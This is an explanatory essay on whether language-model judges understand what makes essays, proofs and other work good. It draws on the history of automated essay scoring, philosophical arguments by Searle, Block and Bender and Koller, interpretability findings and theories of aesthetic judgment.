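# Whether language models understand what makes work good

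## What is being asked when a model judges work

Large language models (LLMs) are programs trained on very large collections of text to produce and respond to language. Teachers, researchers and AI developers now use them to mark essays, comment on research papers, grade mathematical proofs and score the output of other models. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. Its marks can resemble those of a competent person, and it can write reasons for them, but people disagree about whether it understands what makes the work good. A mark can be right because the judge recognised the work's merit, or because it responded to something that usually accompanies merit, such as length or a wide vocabulary.

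### How a language model comes to mark work

A language model is first trained to predict text. Its developers run passages through it and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that comes next. These passages include book reviews, referee reports and teachers' comments. To predict them well, the model has to learn a good deal about how people praise and criticise, though nobody at this stage tells it which criticisms were fair.

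Developers then train the model further on human approval. Usually, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one, and training makes answers like the chosen ones more likely. This often involves a reward model, a second model that learns to predict people's choices. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) points out that generally nobody knows why a given choice was made, perhaps not even the person who made it. The model therefore receives little information about the reasons for the many choices it is trained on.

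To turn such a model into a judge, someone writes instructions for it. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) uses typical ones. They tell the model that it is an essay grading assistant and give it the range of marks, the essay question, the rubric (a written list of criteria, usually with a description of each mark level) and the student's essay. The model has to return a score and an explanation that refers to the rubric. One task was a letter to a local newspaper about the effects of computers, marked from 1 to 6. The rubric reserves a 6 for a letter that takes "a clear and thoughtful position" with persuasive support, and the marker has to decide what counts as thoughtful or persuasive.

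A model judge may score one piece of work at a time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, describes two other formats, in which the judge picks the better of two pieces or rates a piece against a reference answer. Comparison suits collecting preferences for training. Grading and feedback to students need a mark that is meaningful without a comparison, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026) observes that scoring a single mathematical solution against a rubric depends more on logical validity, missing steps and fine decisions about partial credit. The format also affects how much an observer can learn about the judge. Hou and colleagues asked their judges to weigh the relevance, accuracy, clarity and use of citations in two answers to a scientific question, but to reply only with the letter A or B, so the replies did not show how the judges had weighed these criteria.

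### Page's trins and proxes

Computers began grading essays in the 1960s, in a project led by Ellis Page, a former high-school English teacher. *Making the Grade* (Viadero, 1995) reports that Page remembered losing his weekends to grading papers. Project Essay Grade started at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. For its first trial, at least four teachers independently judged each of 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program measured thirty features of each one, including the numbers of commas, apostrophes, prepositions and spelling errors, the average word length, and whether it had a title. A multiple regression then found the weighting of these measurements that best predicted the teachers' ratings.

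In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, Page introduced two words for what the program could and could not measure. A "trin" is a variable of intrinsic interest to the human judge, such as aptness of word choice. A "prox" is a variable the computer can measure that approximates or correlates with a trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words. The strongest single prox was variation in word length, which correlated at 0.53 with the teachers' ratings, compared with 0.34 for the number of commas and 0.04 for the presence of a title. Weighted and combined, the thirty proxes correlated at 0.71. When Page applied the same weights to 138 essays by other students, he saw no practical difference between the computer and the four teachers.

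Some critics had told Page that a machine might manage spelling but would fail at originality. In 1966 he recruited 32 English teachers to rate 256 essays on five traits, including creativity, with eight teachers rating each essay. The same thirty proxes, the measurable text features his program used, predicted the creativity ratings about as well as those for ideas or style. But the program probably didn't understand originality, since it counted features such as commas and slashes and, by Page's own account, largely ignored word order.

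Page called his method "rating simulation", meaning that it reproduced human judgement without much concern for how people arrive at it. He kept the name "master analysis" for a deeper reading that he hoped later programs would perform. He was less consistent about what the proxes were supposed to approximate. He defined a trin as a quality such as aptness, but in describing his procedure he wrote that the teachers' judgements "formed the trins". The difference is usually harmless, but it matters where teachers overlook or misjudge something, because a program can then get better at predicting their judgements without approximating the quality itself any better.

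Page revived the system in the 1990s, and one student, Nicolas Wright, set out to fool it. Wright told Viadero that he got a high score for a grammatical essay arguing that an outdoor recreation club would be too dangerous for children because of rabid aardvarks, and sharks and tsunamis in the swimming pools. Some educators worried that teachers would coach pupils to write long essays instead of good ones. Page and his colleagues replied that they did not plan to disclose which variables the computer measured, so teachers would not know them. They more or less conceded the point, since secrecy is needed only if pupils could raise the proxes without improving their writing.

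Later systems measured things closer to what teachers care about. The Intelligent Essay Assessor compared an essay's words with textbooks and hand-graded examples. One of its makers told Education Week (1998) that it could treat an operation by a doctor and surgery by a physician as much the same thing. E-rater, which the Educational Testing Service (ETS) has used since 1999, came to rely on a small set of features for grammar, style, vocabulary and organisation. Its organisation score measured how far an essay fell short of a five-paragraph plan with three main points, and a fourth point earned nothing. The makers of these systems already disagreed about how to describe them. According to *Taking a Spin on the Intelligent Essay Assessor*, the company behind that product made bold claims about understanding meaning, while ETS avoided saying even that e-rater "read" essays. Two ETS researchers,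 Attali and Burstein (2006), wrote in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* that automated scorers do not read and understand essays as people do, and used Page's terms to explain the difference.

With an LLM judge, nobody has to choose the features or fit the system to a few hundred marked essays on the question at hand. The model takes the standard in ordinary words, processes the whole text in order, and can give reasons. This makes it a far better candidate for understanding than Page's program was, but it also makes the matter harder to settle, because there is no list of thirty measurements to inspect. Researchers sometimes give the model proxes anyway. Hou, Ciuba and Li (2025), in *Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features*, added up to ten counts to the marking instructions, such as the number of unique words and of sentences, and told the model that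 higher values typically go with higher grades. On the main dataset, this brought a small open model closer to the human marks on average, but did not do so for GPT-4.

### Three hypotheses

Asking whether a model understands what makes work good conflates three different accounts of what happens when it gives a sensible mark. One can tell these accounts apart by distinguishing a standard from its purpose, which is what the standard is meant to achieve.

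The surface hypothesis is that the model responds to surface features, which are properties of the wording or layout that can change while the content stays the same. Examples include length, a confident tone, and things that look like references. If this is right, the mark should change with these features. Padding should raise it, and plain wording should lower it even when the thought is better.

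According to the imitation hypothesis, the model has learned what human markers reward. Markers reward sound arguments and apt examples, so the model responds to those too, but it doesn't grasp why they matter. In *MARC*, Elliott imagines a technically perfect essay scorer that nobody can fool and that builds its marks from whatever best predicts a senior examiner's awards. Elliott argues that if the examiner's awards are valid, meaning that they measure what they should, then the machine's must be valid too. The argument is persuasive for scripts like those the machine learned from, but not for kinds of script the examiner never marked, and the machine inherits the examiner's blind spots. So a model that imitates markers should cope well with familiar ways of meeting the letter of a standard while missing its purpose, because markers have complained about those for years, but it should become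 unreliable when the mismatch is new.

The purpose hypothesis is that the model understands what each standard is for. If so, the model's marks should fit that purpose even in cases no marker has seen. They should also change when the purpose changes but the work and the wording of the standard stay the same.

A model might understand some standards and only imitate others. It could grasp why an essay should be legible but merely imitate markers when judging the use of evidence. Human examiners sometimes have to predict another person's judgment too. Elliott notes that examiners in England have to ask what mark the Principal Examiner would give a script. An examiner can do this and still know what the mark scheme is for.

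### One standard and two paragraphs

The standard "support claims with sources", for example, is usually meant to give the reader reason to believe the claim. Suppose two students both write that a random group of 23 people will more likely than not include two who share a birthday.

One student adds a citation to a history of the calendar for the date of the Gregorian reform and another to a table of national statistics for the number of births in a year. Both sources exist and contain what the student reports, but neither is relevant to the claim.

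The other student cites no source and calculates the probability. If all 365 birthdays are equally likely, the chance that 23 people all have different ones is 365/365 × 364/365 × … × 343/365, or about 0.493, so the chance that at least two people share a birthday is about 0.507. A reader with a calculator can check every step. A careful marker might still want a source for the assumption that birthdays are evenly spread, or a note that an uneven spread would only make a match more likely.

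The table gives the mark that each kind of judge should award for support, with two variations added.

| Paragraph | Responds to surface features | Imitates human markers | Grasps the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two accurate but irrelevant citations | High | Low if markers often objected to such padding, otherwise high | Low |
| No citations, correct derivation | Low | Uncertain, and probably low if the markers it learned from read mostly history or English essays | High |
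| No citations, derivation with a wrong step | Low | Depends on whether markers checked the working | Low |
| No citations, correct derivation, in an exercise on finding sources | Low | Depends on what markers did in such exercises | Low |

A single low mark for the derivation is weak evidence that the judge misunderstands the standard's purpose. In the last row a low mark is correct, because the standard there is meant to make students practise using a library. A judge that understood the purpose might also mark the derivation down because its instructions say "sources" and it takes them literally, as a conscientious examiner sometimes must. The pattern of marks across the rows and the judge's comments are more informative. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests judges against a deliberately incomplete record. It uses the judge's stated reason to decide whether a finding counts,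 because a judge in that task can easily flag an error for the wrong reason. It also cites work by Qian and colleagues in which judges checking citations accepted claims that the cited passages did not support.

Real judges do not fit neatly into the columns. Hou and colleagues altered the reference list of one answer in each of 169 pairs of answers to research questions, leaving its text and numbered citations alone. The judges were four open models, well behind the best of 2026, and they could not open the sources. When the list had wrong years or scrambled titles, all four chose the altered answer less often, by 6 to 20 percentage points. A judge that only counted citations would not have changed its choices, since the number of citations stayed the same. Yet the models penalized random wrong years from the past more than years in the future, although a future publication date is plainly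 impossible. Attaching the web links to the wrong titles, which would send a reader to the wrong source, made the least difference. In the unaltered answers to the same questions, human judges tended to reject an answer whose citations and reference list did not match, and the models showed no comparable tendency. That comparison is a correlation, and Hou and colleagues leave open how far the models' preferences depend on whether a citation is valid. The results count against the crudest form of the surface hypothesis, but they offer little support for the view that these models were judging whether a reader could rely on the references.

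Ordinary essays seldom contain cases as clear as the two birthday paragraphs, because students who cite sources mostly cite relevant ones, and students with more to say mostly write more. *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring* (Jeon and Strube, 2021) reports that in the standard collection of marked school essays, length alone correlates at about 0.70 with the human score. On that collection, a very simple neural network designed to penalise short essays performed about as well as more elaborate networks. It fell behind one of them on a second collection, where length and score were less closely tied. Attali and Burstein had made a similar point about earlier scorers. A system that uses only length can agree with human markers almost as well as they agree with one another, but "clearly, such a system is not valid". On ordinary essays, then, a judge that responds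 to surface features, one that imitates markers and one that understands the purpose of the standard may all give much the same marks.

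## Arguments about whether a system trained on text can understand

Some philosophers and linguists hold that a program that learns from text cannot understand anything, so a language model cannot grasp the purpose of a standard, however well it grades work. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a heated dispute among AI researchers over whether models understand language, and the situations it describes, "in any humanlike sense". According to *Understanding Understanding* (2024), the survey does not define understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer conclude that researchers need to define different modes of understanding, and that a machine's may differ from a person's.

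Much of the sceptical case goes back to thought experiments by the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block and the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Each depends on a different premise, and some premises fit better than others when the model's task is marking essays.

### Following rules without understanding

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued against "strong AI", his name for the view that a computer running the right program literally understands. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger at a restaurant, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't state whether he ate the hamburger, but such a program could answer that he didn't, because its makers had given it a representation of what people generally know about restaurants.

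Searle knew no Chinese. He imagined sitting in a locked room while people outside passed him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing certain symbols back. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he returns answers, but he does not know this. The rules are so good that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and to someone outside the two sets of answers seem equally good. Yet he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. The argument has three steps:

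1. Searle could carry out any program by hand, as he does in the room.
2. He could do so without understanding the Chinese.
3. Running a program is therefore never enough, by itself, to produce understanding.

One common objection is that Searle is only part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands. He replied that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be part of him, and since he would still understand no Chinese, neither could it. This does not follow in general, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks, as when a large building contains a small room. Searle's other point is harder to answer. He argued that the only reason to credit the system with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is what is in dispute.

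He treated other proposals the same way. If the computer controlled a robot, some of the symbols would come from a television camera, but the man in the room would not know that. If the computer simulated every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, the man could do the same by opening and closing valves in a set of water pipes.

Given enough time, a clerk could also work out a marking model's verdict by hand, multiplying and adding without ever learning that the numbers represented an essay. The sceptical conclusion follows only if the clerk's lack of understanding is also the model's, which defenders of the system deny. But the argument applies to every program, and Searle supposes that the program's answers are perfect. On his view, a model that rewarded the birthday derivation, rejected the irrelevant citations and did as well in every new case would understand no more than Page's comma-counting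 program. A student would still care a great deal which of the two marked her work. Searle's argument is about whether the symbols mean anything to the machine, and it offers no way to tell a model that responds to an essay's length from one that responds to its reasons.

### Stored answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He was attacking the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. Suppose that a large team lists every conversation two people could type in an hour and keeps those in which one side's remarks are sensible. A machine stores the list. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. When the person replies, it looks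 for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. The machine would always respond sensibly, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers had thought of every remark.

Block considered the objection that such a list would need about 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that the machine need only be logically possible, because he was refuting a claim about what intelligence is. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects his conclusion on other grounds, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

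The corresponding marking machine would store every possible essay with an examiner's mark beside it. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words gives 10<sup>900</sup> strings of 300 words, and even the small fraction that make sense would be far too many to store. The models that Mitchell and Krakauer discuss have billions to trillions of adjustable numbers, so a model cannot be looking up its mark for an essay nobody has written before.

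Block also described a more modest machine that a sceptic about essay marking could take more seriously. It combines a small set of stored conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program that looked for words such as "father" and returned a stock reply. A marking model might likewise combine remembered comments with cues that trigger them.

Another of Block's examples resembles the imitation hypothesis. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other, so he plays brilliantly without any skill. Similarly, a model that marks essays well might only be reproducing the judgments of the examiners it learned from. But the model, unlike Jones, has no expert to consult about each new case, so it must apply what it learned from examiners to essays they never saw. Block allowed that a machine with general mechanisms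 for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, so his argument leaves open whether a marking model does.

### Words without the world

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that language models cannot learn meaning from text alone. They call the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, its form, and they define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. Formally, meaning is a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of things that speakers intend to communicate. Each pair (e, i) in M consists of an expression e and an intent i that people can use e to evoke. To understand is to recover i from e. A model trained only on text sees many examples of e but none of i, so Bender and Koller conclude that it has no way to learn the relation between them.

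Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with two English speakers on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands or anything on them, but it learns to predict one islander's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place. It handles small talk well. When the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only send "Cool idea, great job!", because similar messages used to get that reply. When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!"

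Searle and Block supposed that the machine's answers were perfect, but Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form will fail a sensitive enough test. People constantly find new things to say, and Bender and Koller's octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies to keep up. This suggests that a language model would have trouble marking essays unlike those in its training text, which the imitation hypothesis also predicts.

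Bender and Koller assume that the system has learned from form alone, which is doubtful for a marking model. They exempt systems whose training data specify how pieces of text are related in meaning. They also accept that a system could learn meaning from other kinds of data, to the extent that those data represent what speakers intend. Human choices between two answers, and essays with teachers' marks, connect text with a reader's verdict, which lies outside the text. But a mark of 4 out of 6 conveys little about the teacher's reasons, so the assumption may still be partly true. Current models do give sensible advice about bears and sticks, but this does not refute the argument about form, because most of them have trained on more than bare text. That training also makes the octopus a poor analogy for them.

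The missing connection also matters more for some kinds of work than others. A marker who had never handled rope might miss a fault in the catapult instructions, but checking the birthday derivation takes only arithmetic. Bender and Koller also place abstract subjects outside language, so they would not fully exempt arithmetic from their argument. But text can convey much more of what there is to know about multiplication than about coconuts.

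### What someone who understands can do

Many philosophers approach understanding by asking what it enables a person to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who knows many facts from memorising a textbook but understands very little. On a widely held view, the student fails to grasp how the facts connect. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, find versions of this view in several philosophers, including Wittgenstein, who described understanding as "seeing connections". They add that someone who grasps the connections can cope with new circumstances and work out what would happen if things were different.

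The philosopher Alison Hills turned this into a list of abilities in *Understanding Why*. Suppose p is true because q. Someone who understands why p can follow another person's explanation of it and can explain it in their own words. They can draw the conclusion p from q, and if told that p, they can give q as the reason. They can do both in a similar case, with a different conclusion p′ and different reasons q′. For a judge of work, p might be "this paragraph gives the reader good reason to believe its claim", and q the steps that make it so.

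| Ability | What a judge of work would have to do | How it could seem to do so without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an explanation | Change the mark when someone points out a real fault, and keep it when the objection is bad | Give way to objections that sound expert |
| Give an explanation | Name what makes this particular piece succeed or fail | Repeat comments that suit most work with that mark |
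| Draw the conclusion from the reasons | Reach the mark from the merits and faults it has found | Settle on a mark and write reasons to fit |
| Handle changed cases | Move the mark when a relevant detail changes, and hold it when an irrelevant one does | Reproduce what markers did when they met the same change |

How a language model judges altered versions of a piece of work deserves the most weight as evidence of understanding, because the model can produce a fluent explanation for almost any verdict. The altered versions also have to be new, or the model may only be repeating markers' judgments.

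Hills requires the explanation to be true, but does not require the person to know that it is. De Losada, in *Understanding Requires Knowledge*, objects that this forces Hills to credit people with understanding in some cases where doing so is very unattractive. The disagreement could matter for a model that gives the right reasons only because it happened to train on sound comments. If that luck keeps the model from knowing that its reasons are true, Hills could still say it understands, but de Losada would say it does not.

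The list leaves out feeling and having something at stake, which some people think judgement requires. Block's machine would also satisfy the list, because its programmers could have stored a good answer to every question about every altered essay. Anyone who accepts Block's argument therefore has to ask both whether a model can do these things and how it does them.

### Mechanisms inside the model

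Beckmann and Queloz try to answer that question with findings from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside models. At each layer, a model processing a piece of text produces a long list of numbers called activations. The list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding and identify a mechanism for each.

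Conceptual understanding depends on features, which are directions in this space. The further the point lies in a feature's direction, the more strongly the model represents that feature. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. The bridge feature was sensitive, because it responded to many descriptions of the bridge, in different languages and in pictures. It was also specific, because it activated most strongly only for this bridge, not for bridges or landmarks in general. To test whether the feature had a causal role, the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its own physical form. The model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.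 Beckmann and Queloz note that researchers still debate whether sparse autoencoders find the features a model actually uses.

In a model that marks student work, a comparable feature might activate on unsupported claims, however the student words them. It would not activate on claims that are merely brief or plain, and strengthening it would lower the mark.

State-of-the-world understanding links features according to how things are. Some links are fixed, such as the one in a model's learned weights between the Golden Gate Bridge and San Francisco. Others have to change as the situation changes. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of the board game Othello, in which one move can flip many discs. The model never saw a board or the rules, but it reliably predicted legal moves, even in games that began with an opening withheld from training. Li and colleagues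 then trained probes, which are classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations, and recovered the state of the board with an error rate as low as 1.7%.

Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptic who compares Othello-GPT's internal board to the jet streams an expert could pick out in a climate model's activity. The sceptic points out that nobody would say the climate model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz answer that the board is much easier to find. Nanda and colleagues recovered it with the simplest kind of probe, once they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The model also used the board to choose its moves. When researchers altered its internal representation of a disc, it chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. This poses a problem for Bender and Koller's argument, because Othello-GPT learned from form alone and still came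 to track the state of the board, which was not in the transcripts. They could reply that the model has only a reflection of the game's meaning. Beckmann and Queloz also warn against drawing broad conclusions from a closed world of 64 squares.

Principled understanding is the grasp of a rule that unifies many facts. Its mechanism is a circuit, a part of the network that performs a reusable computation. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer model on addition modulo 113, in which the numbers wrap round to 0 after 112, so that 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The model first memorised its examples and did badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums shot up to nearly 100%. The researchers found that it had learned to treat each number a as an angle, 2πka/113, and to add angles using the standard identities, such as

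cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

In effect, it then gave each possible answer c the score

Σ<sub>k</sub> cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is highest when c is correct. With k = 1 alone, the neighbouring answers score almost as well. The model therefore combined five values of k, and only the correct answer scores highly on all five. The change from memorising to calculating happened only when the training also penalised large weights, which favours simple, general solutions.

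A model can contain such a circuit and still not rely on it. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel, from memorised passages and shallow shortcuts to circuits that apply a principle. Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its internal representation of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb were then good enough. In studies of syllogisms, researchers found a circuit that handled logical form correctly, but mechanisms that responded to content could override it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument if it concluded that some apples are institutions than if it concluded that all apples are fruits. An essay marker with the same fault would penalise sound arguments for surprising conclusions.

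Beckmann and Queloz think the useful question is which mechanisms produce a particular output. In their view, good performance cannot answer it, because even broad success may come from many shallow heuristics.

### Whether an internal state can be wrong

Anyone who has a concept can misapply it. A marker who understands what supporting a claim involves can still think that a paragraph does this when it does not. Some philosophers hold that the possibility of such mistakes is essential to having a concept. This raises a difficulty for networks, because a feature becomes active as a result of the numbers fed into the network, and it is not obvious what would make that activation correct or incorrect.

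Beckmann and Queloz give two answers from the philosophical literature. One is that it may be enough that people can assess how the model applies the concept, as they do during and after training. The other appeals to function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts were selected for pumping blood, and a heart that fails to pump is defective. Mollo and Millière argue that training is also a form of selection and gives a model's internal states functions in a similar way. If a state has the function of representing the Golden Gate Bridge, its activation in response to something else is an error.

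These answers can conflict for a marking model. Suppose teachers overrate long essays, and training strengthened an internal state because it helped predict their marks. If the state's function is to predict marks, it works correctly when it responds to padding. Someone judging by the purpose of the marking standard would call the same response a mistake. Page wavered between the same two standards when using the word "trin". Appealing to function explains how a state can be wrong about something, but the function of a model's states may be to track approval rather than merit.

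### Statistical patterns

Saying that a model "learned statistical patterns" describes how its training works and leaves open what it learned, so it does not rule out understanding, although people often contrast the two. Throughout training, the addition model adjusted its weights to fit examples. This first gave it a memorised table and later a method of adding. Both gave the right answers on the training examples, and the phrase describes both equally well. The method also shows how a learner can handle new cases without memorising an answer to each one. Similarly, a model that learned regularities in how people judge essays may have learned that long essays do well, or that an argument fails when a step does not follow, since the same marked essays contain both regularities.

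A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that a marking model has learned the right thing. The best argument for this doubt comes from Beckmann and Queloz's own claim that a model learns a distinction only if it helps with prediction. Addition modulo 113 has an exact rule, and a model that lacks it or an equivalent will get new sums wrong. With essays, cruder cues such as length can predict marks fairly well. Training may therefore do little to make a model separate merit from what usually accompanies it, especially where the markers themselves confuse the two. Even if the model has learned what a standard is for, a simpler mechanism may determine the marks it gives.

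This is a good reason not to infer that a judge understands argument from the fact that a small network can discover addition. It is less convincing as a prediction about models trained on a large share of everything people write. Their training text includes complaints about padding, which a model can predict more easily if it distinguishes an argument's length from its strength. Nobody can tell by reflection alone how much this counts against the view that models rely on cruder cues. But unlike Searle's position, that view makes a testable prediction that an essay's mark should hardly change if someone breaks its argument and leaves its length, tone and citations alone.

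## Arguments about whether judging quality needs experience or something at stake

A language model might understand every sentence of a story and still judge its quality poorly. Several philosophers have argued that judging quality takes more than understanding. On their views, a judge may also need to respond to the work with feeling, to have done work of that kind, or to care about getting the verdict right. Most of them were thinking about human judges, often of paintings or poems, long before programs were used to mark essays.

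How widely their arguments apply depends on what the work is for. A ghost story is meant to frighten its readers, so nobody can say how well it succeeds without mentioning what it is like to read. A proof is meant to establish that a theorem follows from certain assumptions, and whether it does so doesn't depend on anyone enjoying it. A lot of student writing has both kinds of purpose. For example, a letter to a newspaper about the effects of computers has to give reasons that support the writer's position, but it also has to hold the reader's attention.

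People use the word "taste" for two kinds of judgment. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), which compares people's ratings of images with those of language models, uses "aesthetic evaluation" for something that varies widely between people and, unlike mathematics, has no clearly defined right answers. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) defines taste so that there is a right answer. An AI agent on a long task often has to choose a direction before it has evidence about which will work. A model with good taste picks the candidate direction c with the higher expected outcome, E[U | h, c], where h is the work so far and U measures how well things turn out. Its score is the fraction of these choices it gets right. Since a good choice can still end badly through poor execution, the researchers compare records of agents' work that differ only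 in the choice. Choosing promising directions is much of what people mean by a scientist's good taste in problems, and the formula has no term for feeling. To apply it to ghost stories, someone would first have to define U to include how frightened the reader is.

### Experiencing the work

In 1790, Kant argued that nobody can settle whether something is beautiful by collecting other people's opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) quotes his remark that if a man sees no beauty in a poem, the praise of a hundred other people "will not force his innermost agreement". Kant thought that proof would also fail, because the man has no principle from which to deduce that the poem is beautiful. In 1980, the philosopher Richard Wollheim stated a related view, known as the acquaintance principle. He wrote that judgments of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand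 experience of their objects", and that one person can pass them on to another only "within very narrow limits".

A sceptic about model judges could use the principle like this:

1. Anyone who judges a work's aesthetic value must base the judgment on first-hand experience of the work.
2. A language model has no experiences.
3. A language model therefore cannot judge a work's aesthetic value.

The second premise is a claim about consciousness, and the literature on aesthetic judgment doesn't settle whether it is true. The first premise conflates two requirements, contact with the work itself and an experience of it. Philosophers who discuss the principle mostly have contact in mind. Their usual example is a person who has never seen a painting and takes someone else's word that it is beautiful. A model marking a short story, by contrast, receives every word the author wrote. Human readers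 of fiction also depend heavily on imagination, and Tooming argues in *Layered Imaginative Acquaintance* that the standards for each kind of artwork determine whether imagining counts as genuine acquaintance or only as a substitute. So for written work, the sceptic has to rely on the requirement of experience.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Malcolm Budd replies to the principle by pointing out that a person may need some experience of green to understand the word, but doesn't need to have seen a particular object to understand the claim that it is green. The same could hold for beauty. Someone who has seen many beautiful paintings could then understand the claim that another one is beautiful without seeing it, but the argument doesn't extend to a model that has never found anything beautiful.

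Other philosophers defend first-hand judgment for reasons that have little to do with whether the verdict is correct. Robert Hopkins allows that another person's word may give us knowledge of a work's beauty, but thinks some further norm forbids us to form our beliefs that way. For C. Thi Nguyen, the point of engaging with art is to work out one's own judgments, so someone who defers to a critic is like a marathon runner who takes a taxi to the finish line. These arguments give people reasons to keep reading and judging for themselves, but no reason to think that a model's mark is wrong, since a teacher who asks for the mark isn't doing so for the model's benefit.

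The version that counts against model judges is therefore the one that says knowledge requires experience. That version has trouble accounting for ordinary practice. Nanay, in *Acquaintance Principle, imagination, and mental imagery*, asks why anyone should read film critics if nothing they write can justify a judgment about the film. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* accepts that people sometimes make judgments of taste by induction or on authority, but maintains that judgments of taste are mostly based on felt responses. *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics* (2023), however, argues that a suitably qualified version of the principle survives the usual counterexamples, including works of conceptual art.

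The best reply on behalf of a model is that it could know how readers will respond without responding itself. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026) reports that AI systems predicted a person's ratings of images more accurately than other people did. The human predictors' errors leaned towards their own ratings, so their own responses to the images seem to have made their predictions less accurate. The people being predicted also changed their ratings over time by more than the AI's average error.

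A Kantian would answer that a forecast of ratings is not a judgment of beauty, because someone who calls a poem beautiful means that others ought to agree, not that they will. Servaña's *Kantian Ontological Æsthetics* (2026) treats this combination of a subjective basis and a claim to universal validity as the best foundation for disputes about AI-generated art. An accurate forecast may be all a publisher needs to decide whether a thriller will grip its readers, but it is not enough for a prize jury that asks whether a novel deserves more admiration than it will get. Training a model to predict ratings does not train it to make the jury's kind of judgment.

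Human ratings may also be a poor record of the response that Kant described. He thought a judgment of beauty must be free of any interest in the object's usefulness. For *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) asked 117 people to rate texts by four language models: an explanation of opportunity cost, an email to a manager and some travel advice. A single factor accounted for 63.2% of the variation in their ratings, and clarity and prose quality contributed to it almost equally. Participants asked to choose a model for its "beauty" tended to pick shorter, more direct writing. Karim concludes that readers treat beauty as part of usefulness. The choice of texts probably exaggerates this, since all of them were practical and most readers found them very clear, so there was little chance of finding one beautiful but useless. But if raters do the same with stories, a model trained on their choices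 would learn little about how to distinguish a moving story from a serviceable one.

This line of argument is about aesthetic value, so it bears on whether a model can judge that a story is haunting, but not on whether it can judge that a derivation contains a wrong step.

### Qualities that no checklist captures

In *Aesthetic Concepts*, Sibley (1959) distinguished remarks that anyone with normal eyesight and intelligence can make, such as that a novel has many characters, from remarks that take taste, such as that the characters never really come to life. By taste he meant an ability to notice things, not personal liking. He accepted that aesthetic qualities depend on ordinary features, so a drawing might be delicate because of its pale shades and curving lines. But he held that no description of ordinary features, however full, could oblige someone to agree that a thing is delicate.

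Sibley compared aesthetic words with several other kinds to show how unusual this is. The right-hand column adds marking criteria that seem to work in similar ways.

| Word | How ordinary features bear on it | A similar marking criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Square | Four equal sides and four right angles always settle it | "Between 500 and 700 words" |
| Intelligent | Many abilities count in favour, none counts against, and enough of them settle it | "Shows wide knowledge of the period" |
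| Valid contract | Offer and acceptance settle it unless there is fraud, duress or the like | "Supports the claim with evidence", unless the evidence is irrelevant or misreported |
| Delicate | Some features can rule it out, but none can guarantee it | "Vivid" or "tightly organised" |

His main evidence is that the same features can help one work and spoil another. Pale colours and slender lines are typical of delicate things, but equally typical of insipid ones. Regular metre and rhyme can make one poem powerful and another monotonous. Critics sometimes fault a patch of colour in one painting that they would praise in another.

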